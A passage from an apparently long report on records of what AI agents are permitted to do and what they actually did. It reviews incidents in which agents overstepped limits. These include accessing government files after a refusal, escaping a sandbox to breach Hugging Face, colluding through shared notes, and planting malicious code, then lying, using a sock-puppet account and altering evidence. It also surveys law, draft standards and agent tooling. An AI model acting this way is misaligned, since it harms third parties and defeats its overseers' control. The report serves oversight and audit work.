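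A daily comparison of this kind might have eliminated most of the 54 days. It would not have shortened the other 30 days, when OpenAI already had the evidence and was deciding what to do with it.

Vague permission from OpenAI wouldn't have made the access compliant either. OpenAI can permit its agent to use the web, but only the Australian government can permit anyone to open non-public files on its servers. An authorisation entry of "web access: allowed" therefore covers the agent's visit to the portal but not what it did after the refusal. For actions on other people's systems, the record should identify the owner's permission as well as the operator's.

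Three other Australian agencies, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, may also have been affected. OpenAI's records could show visits to their systems but couldn't rule out others, because a party can't prove from its own log that the log is complete. The agencies would have to search their own server logs, which would show visits but probably not whose agent made them or what its task was.

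### Hugging Face: two companies with half the evidence each

ExploitGym tests whether an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software supplied for the purpose. OpenAI ran it in July 2026 with agents that were supposed to have no internet access but could install software packages from Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's technical report (2026) describes how agents broke out to the internet through that service, found other people's credentials exposed online, and used them to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

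Both companies had evidence, and OpenAI's began much earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Who had it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission and exchange messages | A team at OpenAI | Leaders who handled the July alerts didn't know its significance |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network | OpenAI | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
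| 5 July | Signs that somebody has taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI | It repairs the service and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Anomaly detection flags an intrusion | Hugging Face | It discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI | It investigates and begins to stop the runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI | It contacts Hugging Face, and the two compare findings |

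Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that the company didn't know which model powered it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began.

The two companies made that connection by matching records by hand. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. Its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Until then, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the activity it had found. OpenAI had authorised a test but did not know what its agents had done elsewhere.

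Of the four incidents, this one had the limit that was easiest to test. The agents were to have no internet access, so any outside connection was a violation, whatever its purpose. Paired records would probably have shown a violation on 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. But an OpenAI team noticed the forbidden access at the time, and neither that nor the later alerts stopped the tests for good. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A formal finding of a violation might have helped if it had gone to someone with the authority and the duty to stop the runs. The on-call staff on 27 June would then have had to decide whether to accept a known violation, which is harder to dismiss than an odd pattern of traffic.

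Some of the agents' actions would have passed a check of each request against its permission. They began exchanging messages by leaving notes in Artifactory, using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them to install packages. OpenAI had not meant agents on separate tasks to communicate, but there may have been no rule against it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates the start of the incident with 70 agents on an offline network. It includes no rule against messaging and describes this as matching the reported set-up. A reviewer would have needed a rule against one agent reading what another had written to catch the notes. The shared credentials would also have made it hard to tell which agent wrote each note.

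The agents' reasoning was another record. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent described its attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope". In another exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In an authorisation record, that "GO" would not have counted as permission, because no authority outside the agents had issued it. The exposed credentials would not have counted either, because they gave the agents access to the accounts without the account owners' permission.

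OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on stored runs from the incident. It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI had not been using it in these tests. This result looks a little better than it is, because OpenAI already knew that the runs contained problems.

Records kept inside the test environment might not have survived. The agents gained administrator control of Artifactory and, on 19 July, a whole group of OpenAI's machines, so they could probably have changed or deleted any log stored there. For an outcome record to be useful, the software would have had to send it outside the environment immediately after writing it. Hugging Face's record may also have gaps. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover".

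Hugging Face used language models to sort through these actions in hours instead of days. The first models it tried, from commercial providers, refused to analyze the log because it was full of real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own machines. Anyone planning to use a model to match records after an incident should check beforehand that the model will process them.

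### The AI Security Institute: a test with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it asked agents to find protected data in a simulated network, running the task 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI had also given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction.

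Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions that AISI classed as outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It wrongly believed this would give it control of a system in the simulated network, as SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports.

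Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and warned the project's maintainer in public. The agent denied the accusation and created a second account, posing as a German engineer, to support its denial. Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. The maintainer rejected the code.

AISI learned of all this on the morning of 28 July, when its security team received an alert that data were leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. By then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days. It is unclear whether Demir's warning came before the alert. A timeline from AISI's technical paper, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), shows the warning but not the alert.

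The alert seems to have depended on the agent's choice of network. AISI was watching for unusual traffic, not for unpermitted actions. An agent that opened accounts and sent emails over an ordinary connection might not have triggered the alert.

AISI had records of what the agents did, and it reviewed the full set of runs afterwards, but it had no written record of what they were allowed to do. Under a permission that read only "internet access: allowed", opening an account or proposing a code change would have looked compliant. AISI's description of the 19 actions as unsanctioned is hard to dispute, but AISI made that judgement after the event, without a written rule. If the scope had been "download tools, and send nothing to any system outside the simulated network", the code change and the emails would have violated it in both action and target.

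An authorisation record might also have caught a mistake before the runs began. AISI had two versions of the simulated network, and some agents on the harder one received the prompt written for the easier one. This led them to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond it. A record containing the version's name and a digest of the prompt would have shown the mismatch. Fixing it would not have prevented all of the behaviour, because some agents with the right instructions behaved the same way.

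After Demir's warning, the agent also tampered with the evidence by replacing the malicious code with something harmless, and it claimed that the original was left over from private testing. Someone looking at the current version would have seen nothing wrong, and Reuters confirmed the story using archived messages and emails from the time. A digest of the first version, taken when the agent submitted it, would have exposed the change.

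The agent publicly thanked the second account for its "independent verification", and the account looked like a second witness. But if the same agent writes two sources, their agreement adds little evidence. A reviewer who wants an independent record therefore has to find out who controls the account behind it.

AISI has since added monitoring that runs during its evaluations, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), its follow-up study.

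### The four compared

| Incident | Limit that a reviewer could have tested | Did the action pass a recording point? | Who had the first evidence | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A freeze, but only in a chat | Probably, since the agent ran on Replit's platform | The user | About a day |
| Medicare | None described, apart from the portal's own refusal | Yes, judging by OpenAI's later findings | OpenAI | 54 days, and 30 more to tell the government |
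| Hugging Face | No internet access | Partly, but agents controlled some of the systems involved | OpenAI for the early signs, Hugging Face for the intrusion | Up to five days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |
| AISI | None on real-world targets | Yes, in the records of each run | AISI or Demir | Up to three days |

A checkable scope would have helped most at AISI, and perhaps in the Medicare case, because records of what happened already existed there. At Replit the limit existed too, and somebody only had to move it to where software could enforce it. The Hugging Face case suggests that better records alone may not solve the problem, since OpenAI had a clear limit and repeated signs that agents were breaking it.

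In all four cases, people could later reconstruct much of what the agent had done, so paired records would mainly have saved time by pointing to the violation before anyone went looking for it. These cases may make existing records look more complete than they usually are, because the comparison can include only incidents that somebody discovered.

People outside the operating team noticed the damage at Replit, the intrusion at Hugging Face and the malicious code in the AISI case. The Australian government was just as well placed to notice the agent's access, since the agent was on its own server. But an outside party's log helps only if someone reads it, and the government learned of the access from OpenAI.

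In three of the incidents, the agents had also run into something they couldn't do. The Medicare portal refused a request, AISI's faulty prompt made a task look impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the intrusion. If outcome records include refusals and failed attempts, operators could start by reviewing the runs in which an agent got stuck and kept going.

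## Laws, standards and products

A company that runs an agent can record both what the agent may do and what it did today, but the main rules and guidance on agents don't require this. Several draft standards would encourage parts of the practice, and common agent software can supply some of the fields in these records.

### What the law requires

The most direct rule on logs is Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, quoted by Zhao, which requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but the refund agent probably would not.

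The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Companies will then have to keep the logs for at least six months.

Article 12 does not require an authorisation record before each action. A system could log a gateway's decision as an event, but the Article does not mention such decisions or specify who should write the log. On its wording, a system that wrote one entry after each action could comply.

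The Act comes closest to requiring a paired record in its rules for identifying people remotely, for example from camera images. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The log must identify those two people, but it need not record what action they expected to follow.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and stop it. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations is not evidence that they can do the first two.

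In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, lists agents that exceed their intended scope and authority among the risks. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, where a person should approve them, and how to restrict what agents can do. The report creates no new legal requirements. FINRA's existing rules require a brokerage to supervise its business whether a person or an agent does the work, but they don't prescribe an authorisation record for each of an agent's actions.

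A contract can create the duty that these rules leave out. For example, a customer could require a signed decision before every refund above £60 and refuse to pay for any refund made without one.

### What the draft standards would add

None of the texts below was final at the date shown, though a contract could still require a company to follow one.

| Text | Subject | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
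| AIMS | Agents' identities and permissions | IETF working-group draft, revision 00, September 2026 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Audit records that several organisations can combine | Individual draft, revision 01, still individual in mid-November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Final draft, at the voting stage since 28 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, for use in Europe | "Under approval" on 29 September 2026 |
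| NIST AI 300-1 | Public documentation of datasets and models | First public draft, July 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation of AI systems | First public draft, August 2026 |

AIMS (AI Identity Management System), the working-group successor to the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. Munoz's companion draft on the IETF's site lists several of these fields from the earlier version: the agent's identifier, the user or system it acts for, the resource or tool, the requested action, the decision on that action, a timestamp, and an identifier that connects related records.

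Zhao points out that these fields omit the action's arguments, such as the recipient or the amount. An entry showing that an agent asked the payments tool to create a refund, and that the gateway allowed it, would read the same for a €40 refund as for a €400 one. A company could therefore record every field on the list and still be unable to find the altered amounts among the 380 refunds. In its list of the ten main risks for agents, OWASP, a software security non-profit, does ask developers to log the arguments.

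AIMS also leaves the policy and the test of compliance up to each deployment. Zhao suggests adding the arguments to the minimum fields and tying each approval to the exact values it covers. The draft acknowledges that interactions with the user during a task may need more design work.

Kühlewind and Birkholz separate permissions from actions more fully. Their architecture has four types of record. An interaction record holds what passed between the user and the agent, such as prompts and approvals. An action record describes a call at the point where it took effect. A delegation record shows one party passing authority to another, and an authorisation transition record shows a permission changing, for example when somebody grants or withdraws it. By replaying the transitions in order, an auditor should be able to work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

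The draft includes a sample of three of these types, and all three samples carry the same trace identifier. Put in order of time, they show what this replay can reveal:

| Time | Type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Action | Agent 42 creates a calendar event, citing permission to write to the calendar |
| 10:01 | Delegation | Agent 42 gives a second agent permission to send email |
| 10:02 | Authorisation transition | The user adds write access to a permission that had covered only reading |

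If these sample records came from a real job, the agent would have written to the calendar two minutes before the user allowed it to. It would also have passed on a permission to send email that it doesn't hold in any of the samples. The samples are only illustrations with provisional field names, and a real agent might have had other grants. But a reviewer with only the action record would have seen an action with a matching permission and no reason for concern.

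The sample action record has no arguments or result. It gives the operation as "create_event" without the event's date or guests, and the AIMS fields have the same omission. The four types also leave it unclear where a gateway's automatic refusal belongs, because a refused call never takes effect and doesn't change any permission. B's draft, which he offers as input to this architecture, would resolve this by requiring a signed record of every refusal.

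Kühlewind and Birkholz want the user's software, the agent and the outside service each to record their own part, and an independent auditing service to sign and register the records. They allow the agent's operator to run the store of records instead, but warn that this requires trusting the operator more. They also say their architecture can't help if the outside service refuses to record what happened, or if one operator controls every role and falsifies all the records.

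In May 2026, Kühlewind and her co-proponents, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft, asked the IETF for a meeting to set up a working group on these records (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability*, or AUDIT). They expected about 100 people to attend. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to Kühlewind's page on the IETF site, which gives no reason. B published his draft five weeks later, still describing it as preparation for the proposed group. The proponents can ask again, but for now no dedicated group exists to reconcile the overlapping records defined in the drafts by B, Munoz and Mih.

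ISO/IEC 24970 may become the first finished international standard on AI logging. ISO's vote on a final draft normally lasts eight weeks, so this one should have ended in late October. Anyone who sees it cited in a contract should check whether ISO has published it and which edition the contract refers to. The European text, prEN 18229-1, may matter more to companies covered by the AI Act. If the European Commission formally recognises a standard under the Act, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

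The American standards agency, NIST, has not yet specified a record of this kind either. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how to log agents' actions reliably and connect them to a person's authorisation, in a concept paper titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST's July draft on documentation covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to later work. Its templates have room to describe the model behind a refund agent but no field for the gateway that limits the agent. Zhao sent NIST a comment proposing that developers also document what determines whether an action requested by the model takes effect.

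### What agent software records

Most agent frameworks let a developer run code before and after a tool call, which is enough to write both records. The developer usually has to add that code.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes hooks, which are scripts that run at set points. A "PreToolUse" hook receives the tool's name and arguments and can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. A "PostToolUse" hook receives the arguments and the tool's response. A developer could use the first to save an authorisation record and the second to save an outcome record.

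If the first hook's script ends with exit code 2, Claude Code blocks the call, but most other errors let the call continue. A script that crashes because the disk is full could therefore let the agent carry on without a record. The developer has to catch such errors and exit with code 2, then test this by making the log unavailable.

According to OpenAI's documentation, its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, records a trace by default that includes the model's outputs and tool calls. A developer can also mark a tool as needing approval, so that the job pauses until the application approves or rejects the call. The trace goes to OpenAI's servers by default, so the operator can't simply edit a file to change it. But the operator's own program writes the trace and can switch tracing off, so the trace isn't an independent record.

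LangChain, another framework, lets a person approve, reject or edit a tool call. Editing complicates the matching of records. If the agent asks to refund €90 and the owner changes this to €60, the authorisation record must contain the digest of the edited request, or the approved €60 refund will look like a violation. Keeping the original request as well would show that the agent had asked for more than the owner approved.

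These features are part of the agent's own software, so whoever controls that software can change or remove them. A separate gateway is safer, and Munoz's reference implementation is a working example. However, it copies digests, doesn't reliably produce outcome records, and has other gaps that matter to a buyer.

The software doesn't yet use COSE_Sign1, the signature format that Munoz requires for a SCITT statement. It signs a text version of the Permit's digest instead, so none of the Permits it produced in July qualified as SCITT statements. They can still be useful evidence, but describing them to buyers as "SCITT-compatible" would be inaccurate.

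Somebody outside the company would also find it hard to write an independent verifier, because the draft leaves the full list of fields, the formula for the log's digests, the error codes and the export format to the company's specification. Some details are easy to get wrong. For example, the software signs a Permit's digest as hexadecimal text without a prefix but adds "sha256:" in front when it signs an export, so a verifier that confused the two would reject genuine records. The company publishes its own verifier, but the verifier's output format still changes between versions.

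The software labels each record with one of four grades of evidence, from "independently_verifiable" down to "unverified", a feature worth copying. A buyer could ask any vendor how many of last month's actions fell into each grade, which would be more informative than a claim that every action has a record.

### A payment mandate and the later charge

Payments suit paired records better than most of an agent's work because the merchant and the bank already keep their own records of each charge. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. A log entry such as "payment executed" would not show which of the three agents made the mistake.

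The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, provides a record of what an agent may do, using signed statements called mandates. If the user is present at the purchase, she approves a Cart Mandate, which fixes the items and the price. If she will be away, she signs an Intent Mandate beforehand, which sets conditions the agent must meet. The card network and the bank receive a Payment Mandate, which shows that an agent was involved.

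Suppose a customer signed an Intent Mandate for one refundable economy ticket to Lisbon, to be bought by 18:00 on Friday for no more than £180. Her bank statement then shows a charge of £640.

| Condition in the mandate | Record to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No more than £180 | Bank statement: £640 | Violation |
| Economy class | Airline's booking: business class | Violation |
| Refundable | Airline's fare conditions: no refunds | Violation |
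| One ticket | Airline's booking: one | Pass |
| Bought by Friday at 18:00 | Airline's booking: Thursday at 15:20 | Pass |

The bank statement would have revealed only the first problem. A £170 ticket that she couldn't cancel would have passed a check against the bank's records but failed one against the airline's, so a reviewer needs both sets of records.

The table shows that the purchase broke the mandate, but not who is at fault. To find out, the reviewer needs the request that each agent passed on. If the user's agent asked the agency for a refundable economy ticket and the agency's agent asked the airline for business class, the error began at the agency.

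A Cart Mandate is easier to check because it contains the exact purchase. The charge may still differ from it for innocent reasons. A shop may charge separately for two parcels, a hotel may first reserve more than the final bill, and a bank may convert the currency. The reviewer should therefore add up all the charges under one mandate, subtract any refunds, and decide beforehand how large a difference to accept.

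Each charge on the bank statement also has to be checked against the mandates. A charge without a mandate may mean that the agent used a saved card at a shop that doesn't support the protocol, or that the user bought something herself. Giving the agent its own card number would distinguish the two.

Kühlewind and Birkholz mention the EU's Payment Services Directive, PSD2, among the laws that require payments to be authorised and auditable. For many online payments, the customer's bank must obtain an authentication code tied to the amount and the payee before it pays. If the customer later denies authorising the payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. A record that somebody used her card isn't necessarily enough to show that she agreed.

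This is closer to a legally required authorisation record than anything in the AI Act. But the duty applies to payment companies, many payments are exempt, and the code doesn't cover what the customer is buying. A signed mandate could be useful evidence in a dispute. It is less clear whether an Intent Mandate would count as consent to a charge whose exact amount the user never saw.

### A checklist for a buyer or auditor

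1. Ask the vendor to put its claim in a form you can test, with the policy version, the actions and dates it covers, the records, who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Agree on these before you see any records.
2. Ask for the complete records of an approved request, a refused one and one that timed out. Check that they contain the arguments or a digest of them, and that you can obtain the original text.
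3. Have the vendor change the amount in a test request after the gateway has approved it. The gateway should stop the request, or the records should show the difference.
4. Have the vendor disconnect the log, then check whether the agent can still act.
5. Compare one day of the vendor's records with records you obtain directly from another party, such as the bank. Start from each side in turn.
6. Ask for a list of every key and login that can perform the action, and which of them bypass the gateway.
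7. Check that the model, tools and policy now in use are the versions the vendor documented.
8. If the vendor quotes a score for detecting excessive permissions, ask for the result on each source of data. In Zhao's benchmark, one set of rules scored 0.654 overall, but between 0.411 and 0.961 on individual sources.
9. If the vendor says it follows a draft standard, ask which revision, and which of its requirements the product doesn't yet meet.
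10. Settle in the contract how long the vendor must keep the records, what happens if it loses one, and who must stop the agent when a reviewer finds a violation.
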